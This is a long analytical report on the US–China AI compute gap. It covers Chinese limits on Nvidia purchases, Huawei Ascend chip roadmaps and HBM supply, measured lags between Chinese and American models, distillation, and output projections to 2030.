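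By the highest estimate, Beijing's policy may have kept Chinese companies from adding 840,000 H100e of computing power inside China this year, over 40% of what they could have added. Even that loss is small compared with China's gap to the United States. The extra 840,000, added to the 1.1 million H100e that Chinese chipmakers will produce this year, would have raised China's new supply from just under 5% of Nvidia's output to about 8%.

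Because Nvidia decided to stop shipping in November, a change of policy in Beijing would now release whatever chips are in Hong Kong but would not necessarily bring new deliveries.

Nvidia's production can also limit how many chips Chinese companies get. The RTX Pro 5500 is a less powerful workstation card that complies with US export rules. Chinese customers have ordered more than six million, about half of them for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). One source said Nvidia could make at most three million for the whole world in 2027, and another said partners might get 5% to 10% of what they had requested. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* later cited a Bloomberg report that only tens of thousands would arrive over the next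 few months.

If the card is under the 4,800 TPP limit, each one provides at most 0.3 H100e, so 60,000 would add at most 18,000 H100e and 600,000 at most about 180,000. Beijing's stance on the card is unclear, but supply is so short that its stance may not matter much yet.

### What Chinese chipmakers gain

Chinese suppliers are taking a larger share of their home market. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expects chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon to supply 56% of China's AI server market in 2026, up from 46% in 2025. Chips that internet companies design for themselves would rise from 20% to 23%, and the foreign share would fall from 34% to 21%. These forecasts probably leave out chips rented abroad, and perhaps smuggled ones, so they don't contradict the estimate that American-designed chips still supply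 most of the computing power Chinese firms use.

It is hard to credit Beijing with much of this growth. Cambricon's revenue was about 4.6 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, about 25 times the figure a year earlier. But 2.9 billion of that came in by the end of June, before the reported guidance against the H20. Similarly, Huawei said in August 2025 that its Ascend cloud service had grown from 321 customers to 1,714 in a year. Washington had blocked H20 sales that April, and fear of further American restrictions had given Chinese companies a reason to switch to domestic chips even earlier.

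State investment also came before Beijing began blocking Nvidia. The third phase of China's national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion at the time) in May 2024, compared with the $7.3 billion Huawei spent on chipmaking tools that year. The fund helps Chinese companies build factories whether or not Beijing blocks Nvidia, though investors may be more willing to finance a factory if its customers can't easily buy elsewhere.

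That assurance may be the main thing Beijing's restrictions add. As long as Huawei can sell nearly everything it makes, blocking the purchase of an H200 doesn't give it another sale. That would change if Chinese production caught up with demand. Steering inference towards domestic chips also brings Huawei more feedback from developers, though mainly on inference, where its software is already most usable.

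### The 2027 budgets

Recent reports that Chinese technology companies are moving their budgets to domestic chips are based on a Reuters story that cites four unnamed people and appears in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). The companies were responding to the US rule on remote access and to closer American scrutiny of Nvidia's business, so US actions caused a shift that serves Beijing's goal.

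Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. It is considering giving domestic suppliers up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware, or most of that budget if it loses all access to the hardware. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. None of the three has settled on an amount, because they don't know how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

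If Tencent moved 15 billion yuan of spending to Huawei's 950DT, it could buy about 60,000 cards at September's price, or 30,000 H100e. The same money would pay for about 56,000 B300s, or 127,000 H100e, although Tencent could only have rented those. Some spending will go to chips other than Huawei's. Tencent may buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it has invested in, while Alibaba plans to spend more on its chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance on its own designs.

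### What extra demand can do while memory is short

In the short run, more orders mostly raise prices. The price of a 950DT rose by at least 42,000 yuan between July and September. If Huawei sold all 320,000 of this year's 950DTs at the higher price, customers would pay an extra 13 billion yuan (about $2 billion) for the same number of chips. Much of that could go to sellers of scarce memory, some of them smugglers.

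Over several years, higher prices can pay for more factories, and CXMT already plans to expand in 2027, but US controls restrict some of the tools it needs. Beijing can guarantee Huawei customers for more chips, but that doesn't ensure CXMT can stack enough memory for them.

The new US rule could also increase demand for the remaining capacity. AsiaOne reports that TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and is generally steering them to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are far too old for a leading AI chip. If more of these designers turn to SMIC, they will compete with Huawei for wafers as well as memory. If Tencent and Alibaba then spend more on domestic chips, China's total output could rise by much less than their spending.

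### Whether money is another limit

American companies spend far more on data centres than Chinese ones. ByteDance planned about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) of capital spending for 2026, the Financial Times reported in December 2025, while Amazon alone expected to spend about $200 billion. Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies reached $60.1 billion in its latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These figures are consistent with McGuire's estimate that American cloud companies spend seven times as much as Chinese ones.

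But low spending may result from the chip shortage. According to AsiaOne's sources, Chinese cloud providers' AI investment is likely to slow now that they expect fewer chips, and Tencent will probably spend less in 2027 than this year. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on November 19 that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 GW of data-centre capacity. The companies are also looking for $70 billion of workstation cards, which they would not be doing if they were simply short of cash.

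Those orders exaggerate demand, though. A company that wants 100,000 cards and expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to ask for a million. Prices are better evidence of demand. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is around $112,000 per chip. Some buyers can apparently pay far more than the normal price.

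Money could become the limit if chips were plentiful. At Horinger's cost per unit of power, Alibaba's 20 GW would cost over $600 billion if it were all for AI. In February 2025, the company promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure. Better chips would provide more computing power per dollar. But Chinese cloud companies earn much less than American ones, so they would probably still spend less even if every restriction disappeared.

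### Policy or supply?

Comparing H200 prices in Hong Kong and Shenzhen could help show whether import permits or Nvidia's supply is the main cause of the shortage. If permits were the main problem, the chip would be much cheaper in Hong Kong, and the price gap would show how much buyers would pay for permission to bring it to the mainland. If supply were the problem, the price would be high in both cities. The threefold price rise on the mainland suggests a severe shortage, but without a comparable Hong Kong price it doesn't show which cause matters more.

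Records of individual shipments would be more direct evidence. The House committee's figures cover approvals and end in May. A later release could show where the chips stopped by listing, for each buyer, approvals, departures from the United States, and arrivals in Hong Kong and on the mainland. Nvidia could also say how many H200s it holds for Chinese customers, which would test the figure of 600,000.

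If Beijing admitted several hundred thousand H200s from Hong Kong within a few weeks, it would also test how much Huawei depends on protection. If Huawei's 950DT still sold out at 250,000 yuan, domestic supply would be so short that protection had been giving Huawei few extra sales. If orders fell and the price dropped back towards July's level, Beijing would have evidence that Huawei needed the protection, and Chinese developers would know how much it had added to the price they paid.

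## What the shortage has done to Chinese AI developers

Chinese developers train their models with a small fraction of the computing power used for the largest American ones, but their best models have trailed American models by only about seven months on average. More efficient designs and training on the outputs of American models explain part of this. The shortage is easier to see in delayed releases and in how little computing power developers have left for research.

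### Computing power behind the largest models

Analysts estimate a model's training compute in two main ways. If the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training text, they apply the earlier rule of thumb of six operations per parameter used per token. Alibaba's Qwen3 uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, and Epoch AI's estimate for it corresponds to about 36 trillion tokens:

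6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations

American developers rarely publish these numbers, so analysts often start from the hardware. For example, 100,000 H100s running in FP16 at 40% of their peak speed for 90 days would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders usually have to guess the percentage and the number of days, and an error in either changes the result by the same proportion.

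The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for some leading models of 2025. The last column is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score.

| Model | Released in 2025 | Training compute (operations) | Confidence | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 139 |
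| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 145 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | July | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 139 |

Grok 4 took 33 times as much computing power as Qwen3-Max. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 but took only about four times as much as Qwen3-Max. Grok 3 took almost 90 times as much as DeepSeek-R1 for nearly the same score. Epoch AI thinks the Grok models were probably inefficient for their size. Comparisons with the largest American runs therefore overstate how much computing power a Chinese developer needs to match a good American model.

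Estimates for 2026 are less reliable. Under Cunningham's assumptions, training Moonshot's Kimi K3 took a little over 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and Meituan's own figures put LongCat-2.0 at about half that. TheWhiteBox's *Clarifying Myths in the US vs China War*, a newsletter article, puts Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Mythos above 10²⁷, or more than 45 times K3. The article equates 10²⁷ with about 100 times GPT-4's training compute, but it is 48 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so the figure is only a rough guide. In April, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) judged that the gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically.

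### Measured lags

Analysts can measure the lag between American and Chinese models by comparing the dates on which each country's models first reached a given score. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. American companies developed every model at the frontier in that period.

The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Qwen3-Max is 140 to 153. A score at the bottom of that range would put it about level with o3-mini, which OpenAI had released almost eight months earlier, while a score near the top would match or beat GPT-5, which was only weeks old.

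Later estimates of the gap differ. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by only four months on average. The two comparisons overlap only partly, because many of the leading downloadable models are Chinese but some are American, and some Chinese models are closed.

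Kimi K3 came especially close in July, ranking third on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). K3 beat the leader, Claude Fable 5, on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published.

By December 8, no Chinese model was in that index's top ten. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap was four points. Part of the increase came from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to complex tasks for software agents. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. This gap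 is measured in points and Epoch AI's average is in months, so the two can't be compared directly.

### The nine-month forecast

In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The figure apparently comes from DeepSeek. Its researchers estimated internally in October that their lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six, according to *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026).

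DeepSeek's estimate assumed that Chinese developers would completely lose the ability to train on the outputs of American models. It came before the new chip rule and was not a forecast of that rule's effects. A nine-month lag would be much longer than DeepSeek's own figure, but only one month longer than the lag CAISI measured for V4 Pro. Testing the forecast would require measuring the lag before and after with the same method.

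### What the developers report

At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. He added that Chinese developers were stretched to the limit "just from meeting daily demand", according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

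If developers serve users first, a shortage reduces research and training the most. Suppose an American developer has 10 units of computing power and uses 4 for its users, while a Chinese one has 1 unit and uses 0.8. The American developer has 10 times as much in total but 30 times as much left for research and training.

The November rule on rented chips brought more warnings. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that a future generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop because of reduced access. "It sets everyone back in China," he said, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Alibaba's possible cut to its data-centre target, mentioned earlier, followed a day later. An analyst at Maybank, a Malaysian bank, told Kok and colleagues that DeepSeek and other buyers were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. Executives have a reason to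 blame outside events when they speak to investors, but these statements are consistent with the shortages and price rises described earlier.

The most specific estimate is Moonshot's. It expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each model takes the same amount of work, doubling the time means Moonshot expects to lose about half of the computing power it uses for development. It hasn't published the actual share.

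Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, The News International reports. At the November market price of roughly $7.50 an hour for a B300, $150 million would rent about 2,300 chips for a year. By Cunningham's estimates, those chips could complete K3's pre-training in under four months, so losing them could easily disrupt a six-month schedule.

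Less frequent releases would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. If it releases a model every six months, and each is five months behind the frontier at release, its newest model is five to 11 months behind, or eight on average. With a year between releases, the average is 11 months. The national lag would grow less because other Chinese developers would release models in between.

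Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, has already delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. It instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. A source told The Business Times that the delay was partly due to American companies' defences against training on their models' outputs. The new chip rule didn't cause the delay, but the source said it could push the launch into 2027.

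Start-ups probably have the most to lose. The Maybank analyst said Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu invested early in data centres inside China, while Moonshot and MiniMax may have to rent capacity from these larger rivals.

### Sparse models and short number formats

Chinese developers have made heavy use of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K3 uses less than 4%. A model of the same size that used all of its parameters would need 27 times as much arithmetic per token. That model would probably be more capable, so the reduction in arithmetic for a given level of quality is smaller.

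Sparse models reduce arithmetic much more than memory use. An operator still has to store every expert, because the next token may need any of them. At one byte each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill 2,800 gigabytes, the memory of 35 H100s, before counting users' KV caches. Sparse models ease a shortage of computing power, but they still need high-bandwidth memory, which is also scarce in China.

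Developers can also use shorter number formats. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, largely in FP8. FP8 doubles a chip's speed, but it shortens a training run by less than half because developers usually keep some sensitive steps in longer formats. If 80% of a run's time goes to operations that FP8 makes twice as fast, the run takes 40% less time. Short formats help American developers more when serving users, because Nvidia's B300 gains more speed from FP4 than Huawei's 950 does.

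### Training on American models' outputs

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This lets the developer benefit from the computing power that went into the stronger model without paying for the original research.

Anthropic said in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The News International. Anthropic had earlier accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of the same practice. The company has an interest in the dispute, but it also holds the records of who used its service.

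Distillation doesn't take much text. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. Even 100 billion is about 0.3% of the 35 trillion tokens used to train LongCat. So distillation adds little to the volume of training text, but it can improve post-training a lot.

DeepSeek's own experiments show how uneven the benefit is. The company trained several smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs, and Epoch AI compares their scores:

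| Model | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 72% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 94% | 62% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 93% | 49% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 84% | 34% |

The distilled version with 7 billion parameters came within five points of R1 in mathematics but was more than 20 points behind in science, so looking only at mathematics would exaggerate how much of the gap distillation closed.

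Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing power needed for a broad set of abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Developers still need computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on many tasks, because distillation doesn't replace it. American companies can also limit distillation by keeping their strongest models private or selling them only to selected customers.

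### Why efficiency doesn't close the gap

If a new method halves the computing power needed for a given result, a developer with 10 units can do the work of 20 and a developer with 1 unit can do the work of 2, so the ratio is still ten to one. To narrow it, Chinese developers need methods that help them more than they help their American rivals, or that the Americans can't copy.

Most of what Chinese developers publish is easy to copy. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, says that Chinese laboratories' advances in model design and training have become industry standards. Publishing brings Chinese models more users and outside improvements, but it also lets American companies make the same savings.

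Developers who are behind can also copy the leaders. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is a guess. But a follower has to work out what the leader did and train a new model. If the training alone takes three months, the leader can use that time to improve further.

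Huang's point that scarcity pushes Chinese researchers to find ways to save computing power has some support, since a failed experiment uses less of it on a small model than on a huge one. Epoch AI still doubts that they will find better methods faster than developers with more computing power, partly because some inventions save more on large runs than on small ones. Distillation is the main technique that favors developers behind the frontier, because they can learn from a better model than their own.

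### Whether chips explain the lag

A shortage of chips is a plausible cause of the lag, but the length of the lag doesn't prove it, because Chinese developers may also have worse training data. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer distinguish between Chinese capabilities based on domestic computing power, talent and data, and those derived from the United States through means such as smuggled chips and distillation. They ask what would happen to the gap if American developers slowed down. If Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, it would slow too, because there would be fewer new American outputs to learn from.

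Talent is another possible cause. By Epoch AI's figures, junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told the January conference that Chinese researchers are expert at getting the most out of a few chips but lack the "risk-taking spirit" to define the next paradigm. The shortage may partly explain that lack of risk-taking, since a company that needs nearly all its chips for customers can't use many of them for risky research.

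Release dates can understate how far Chinese developers lag. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie warned at the same conference that the gap may be widening, because American companies have many models they haven't released. If an American company keeps each new model private for three months longer than its Chinese rival does, a seven-month lag between releases means the Chinese model was ready ten months after the American one.

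Close test scores can also hide a large difference in computing power. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a Stanford University finding, published in April, that the top American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart. Scores bunch together when most models can answer most of a test's questions. V4 Pro did worse on CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek had reported, possibly because the model was better prepared for public tests than for unfamiliar ones.

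A good score is also weak evidence of how many people a developer can serve or how many experiments it can run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares a developer short of computing power to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still make one excellent product but can't make many or try out new ones. The commentary's prediction that China would probably match American models in 2025 proved wrong on Epoch AI's index, but its argument about scale still holds. Epoch AI found that even at MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs made up less than half of spending on computing power for research and development.

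The shortage may now be raising the cost of using Chinese models. Huxiu reported that in Artificial Analysis's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 15 points higher. High prices are one way to ration scarce chips, but a model also costs more per task if it needs more tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cost of computing power.

There is fairly good evidence that scarce chips limit research and delay releases, but it is much less clear how many of the seven or eight months the shortage accounts for.

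### Telling the causes apart

Each explanation predicts something different:

| Main cause of the lag | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Computing power | Developers that lose the most rented chips fall furthest behind |
| Access to American outputs | Developers that relied on distillation slow down even if they have plenty of chips |
| Talent | The lag remains when a Chinese developer gets as much computing power as an American one |
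| Release policy | The lag changes when analysts count from the end of training instead of the release date |

The coming months will test the first two, but the results will be hard to interpret because the chip rule and the defences against distillation are taking effect at about the same time. Comparing developers would help. If Moonshot slows down while Tencent and Alibaba, which have more chips of their own, keep to their schedules, a shortage of computing power is probably the main cause. If all three slow down equally, the defences against distillation become a more likely explanation.

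Better data on how developers use their chips would also help. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use for research, training and serving users. The same breakdown for several Chinese developers would test Lin's statement that daily demand takes most of their capacity. If DeepSeek had a twentieth of OpenAI's total capacity but a hundredth of its research capacity, it would be at a serious disadvantage that their similar test scores don't show. If its research capacity were closer to a tenth of OpenAI's, more of the lag would have to be explained by talent, data or release policy.

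## How the gap may change by 2030

Chinese chipmakers will probably produce far more computing power in 2030 than they do now, but still only a small fraction of what Nvidia produces. How much Chinese developers can use will also depend on how many foreign chips they can buy or rent. Epoch AI has projected the output of Huawei and Nvidia, and Rhodium Group has projected the computing power available to each side from all sources. Their estimates of the gap for 2026 to 2030 range from 3 times to nearly 200 times.

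### Huawei's revised roadmap

In September 2025 Huawei announced the 950, 960 and 970 chip series for the next three years. A year later, at the company's annual conference in Shanghai, Huawei's David Wang said the 960 would come in two versions, both earlier than planned. He also scheduled a 980 for 2029, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为全联接大会* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. Epoch AI lists a 990 for 2030.

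| Chip | Launch planned in 2025 | Launch planned now | 8-bit speed | FP4 speed | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | Late 2027 | Early 2027 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 288 | 9,600 |
| Ascend 960PR | Late 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 | 2,000 | 4,000 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 2028 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 288 | 14,400 |
| Ascend 980 | None | 2029 | About 8,000 | About 16,000 | Not stated | Not stated |
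| Ascend 990 | None | 2030 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Speeds are in trillions of operations per second. The 960 and 970 figures come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives the same memory figures for the 960DT after the September announcement. The 980's speeds are calculated from Wang's statement that computing power would keep doubling. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* described the 970's specifications while they were still in development.

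Before Huawei changed its schedule, Epoch AI expected Nvidia's Rubin to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's 950 in FP4 in 2027. If the 960DT arrives on time, Nvidia's lead per chip will fall to just under nine times early that year. The 960DT would also be the first Huawei chip to match the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200, three years after the H200 began shipping, and would have twice the H200's bandwidth.

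The earlier launch may not give China more computing power in total. While HBM is scarce, what matters is how much computing each gigabyte of memory supports:

| Chip | Memory per H100e (GB) |
|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT, 96 GB version | 190 |
| Ascend 960DT | 285 |
| Ascend 970 | 143 |
| Nvidia B300 | 127 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 34 |

If Huawei used a fixed supply of HBM to make 960DTs instead of the smaller 950DTs, it would get a third less total computing power. The 960DT would still be better for very large models, which need a lot of memory close to the processor. Huawei would gain much more total computing power by releasing the 970 earlier, because that chip doubles the speed without adding memory, but Wang gave no earlier date for it.

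The 960PR could matter more to total output than the 960DT. Epoch AI had seen no sign in the published memory specifications that Huawei would use cheaper memory again after the 950PR. Huawei has since scheduled the 960PR without saying what memory it will use. If it also avoids HBM, Huawei could make more 960PRs than the HBM supply would otherwise allow.

Huawei also plans a new SuperPoD for the 960, with an air-cooled version in the third quarter of 2027 and a liquid-cooled one in the fourth. Li (2026) reports in *Huawei Connect 2026* that it is meant for models of up to 10 trillion parameters. Its optical parts sit beside the processors instead of in separate plug-in modules. According to 华尔街见闻, 5,500 of these parts replace 48,000 ordinary modules, cut power use by more than 550 kilowatts and double the time between failures.

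Each optical part carries 7.2 terabits a second, so together the parts carry about 5,000 terabytes a second. The largest 960 system in Huawei's 2025 plan had 15,488 chips, which could send a total of about 17,000 terabytes a second. If the new system is that size, most traffic will have to stay on short electrical links, as in the layered UB-Mesh design described earlier.

### Where the extra speed has to come from

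A chip designer can increase a package's computing power by using denser transistors, larger dies or more dies, and the gains from each multiply. Huawei can't expect much gain from denser transistors. Epoch AI says the 950 and 960 both use SMIC's N+3 process, which fits up to 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The 970 will probably use N+4, which fits about 137 million, or 20% more. TSMC's process for Rubin already fits 224 million.

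The 970 is meant to be four times as fast as the 950, so the other improvements have to multiply its speed by:

4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.3

If the whole gain came from extra silicon, the 970 would need about 2,700 square millimetres of logic, compared with 800 for the 950, or nearly seven dies the size of those in the 950. Huawei might need less, because the H100 gets twice the 950's FP8 speed from about the same area. A better layout or a higher clock speed could therefore provide part of the gain.

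Making 960s from more small dies would take fewer wafers than making them from larger dies. At the defect rate used earlier, 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies work, but only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies do. One wafer would supply enough working dies for about twelve 960s with four small dies each, or about four with two large dies each.

But each extra part makes the package more likely to fail. Suppose a factory attaches each part correctly 98% of the time. A 910C has two logic dies and eight memory stacks, so 82% of its packages would work. With seven logic dies and eight stacks, the figure would fall to 74%, and each failure would waste more good silicon.

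Nvidia is enlarging its packages too. TSMC plans to increase package size from 5.5 times the maximum size of a single die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Feynman, Nvidia's next generation after Rubin, should also use TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process that year.

SMIC's main problem is lithography. The first Ascend 910, launched in 2019, was made with a TSMC process that used extreme ultraviolet light, according to Lockwood's *Ascend 910*. SMIC has to reach similar or higher densities with older machines and repeated exposures. Epoch AI expects SMIC to introduce N+4 and then N+5 over the next five years but to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres this decade. Epoch AI also thinks Chinese-made advanced lithography machines are unlikely before 2030.

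### How LogicFolding works

Huawei's long-term answer is to build upwards. LogicFolding splits a block of logic between two layers of silicon and joins them so closely that they work as one circuit. In outline, a factory does the following:

1. It makes two wafers, each with part of the circuit.
2. It polishes them very flat and lines up many millions of tiny copper pads on their surfaces.
3. It presses the wafers together so that the pads fuse, a technique called hybrid bonding.
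4. It thins the stack, adds vertical channels for power and signals, and cuts it into chips.

Copper pads can sit much closer together than the small solder balls between layers in ordinary HBM stacks, so a signal can cross to the other layer mid-calculation with little delay. Crossing between layers shortens the chip's longest wires, which limit its clock speed. Shorter wires also need fewer buffers, the circuits that boost a signal along the way, which saves area and power.

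Huawei's first chip to use LogicFolding is a 2026 Kirin phone chip. Huawei reports that folding raised the chip's transistor density by 54%, cut its power use by 41% and raised its peak clock speed by 13%. The density figure divides the number of transistors in both layers by the area of one layer. The transistors don't get smaller, so a folded chip needs about as much wafer area per transistor as a flat one. LogicFolding can make each Ascend chip faster and more efficient, but it does little to relieve a shortage of SMIC wafers.

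Folding logic also makes it harder to supply the chip with data, because a second layer adds computing capacity without lengthening the edges where data enters. Huawei hopes eventually to bond memory directly above or below the logic, so that data can enter through the whole face of the die.

Epoch AI expects no folded Ascend chip before the 990 in 2030. Yield is a major reason. If 70% of Kirin dies work, about half of two-layer stacks will have two good dies. For stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies, the share would be only 1% to 2%.

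Losses would be heavy even with the 950's smaller dies. Two wafers now give about 100 working dies. If Huawei bonded the wafers before cutting them, only about 18 stacks would have two working layers, so nearly two thirds of the working dies would be wasted. Huawei could reduce this waste by testing and cutting the dies before bonding them, but it would then have to align each pair separately.

Heat is another problem, because heat from the inner layer has to pass through the other one. A phone chip uses perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend chip uses hundreds. Huawei can improve the process on tens of millions of small, cool phone chips before it tries a large, hot one.

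Huawei's published targets for phone chips rise slowly from 238 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026 to 292 million in 2030, then jump to 400 million in 2031. Two layers of its 2025 technology could hold at most about 310 million, so the jump probably requires a third layer, denser circuits or both. Huawei says the 2031 chips will match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process. But Nvidia will reportedly stack the logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, which would give them more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre. An Ascend 970 made on N+4 would have about a quarter of that density.

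### Output with Chinese memory

Epoch AI projects how many chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT's HBM production will rise from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes Huawei's share of this memory will fall from 75% to 65% as other Chinese chipmakers grow.

On these assumptions, Huawei makes just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about eight times the computing power of its 2026 chips with Chinese HBM. Nvidia's output also grows, from 23 million H100e to nearly 100 million, so Huawei makes around 1% as much. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much as Huawei.

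Huawei has advertised a cluster of almost a million 960s for 2027, according to Forrester. Each 960 provides about one H100e, so one such cluster would use everything Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2028.

In a rougher calculation for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that by the end of that year China makes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Under these assumptions, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e that year. Some analysts expect only 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month, and Epoch AI thinks CXMT's own HBM capacity could reasonably grow tenfold. If Huawei's output rose in proportion to HBM capacity, a tenfold increase would give about 7 to 10 million H100e.

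Epoch AI compares the 12 to 18 million with Nvidia's projected output in 2028, which puts Huawei at 12% to 18% of Nvidia's output. Measured against Nvidia's 2030 output, that would fall to 5% to 8% if Nvidia grew by half in each of the two years, and to 3% to 5% if it doubled each year. Huawei would still be closing the gap quickly, because going from 1 million to between 12 and 18 million in two years means multiplying output by about 3.5 to 4.2 each year.

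A shortage of logic dies could prevent this. At the yields used earlier, with a fifth of packages failing, making 12 to 18 million H100e would take about 98,000 to 148,000 SMIC wafers a month. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have advanced capacity of 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, for all its customers. If 60% of dies worked and N+4 made them 20% faster, Huawei would need only 48,000 to 72,000 wafers a month. The optimistic scenario therefore depends on better logic yields as well as more memory. Electricity would also begin to matter at that scale.

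### From memory supply to performance per chip

Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM into two factors, which multiply:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Gap in computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Gap in total computing power | Nearly 200 times | About 100 times |
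| Gap in total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

China's memory makers close most of the HBM gap by 2028, but Nvidia gets much more computing from each gigabyte of HBM as it moves to Rubin Ultra, a faster version of Rubin. Huawei's disadvantage therefore comes increasingly from its weaker chips.

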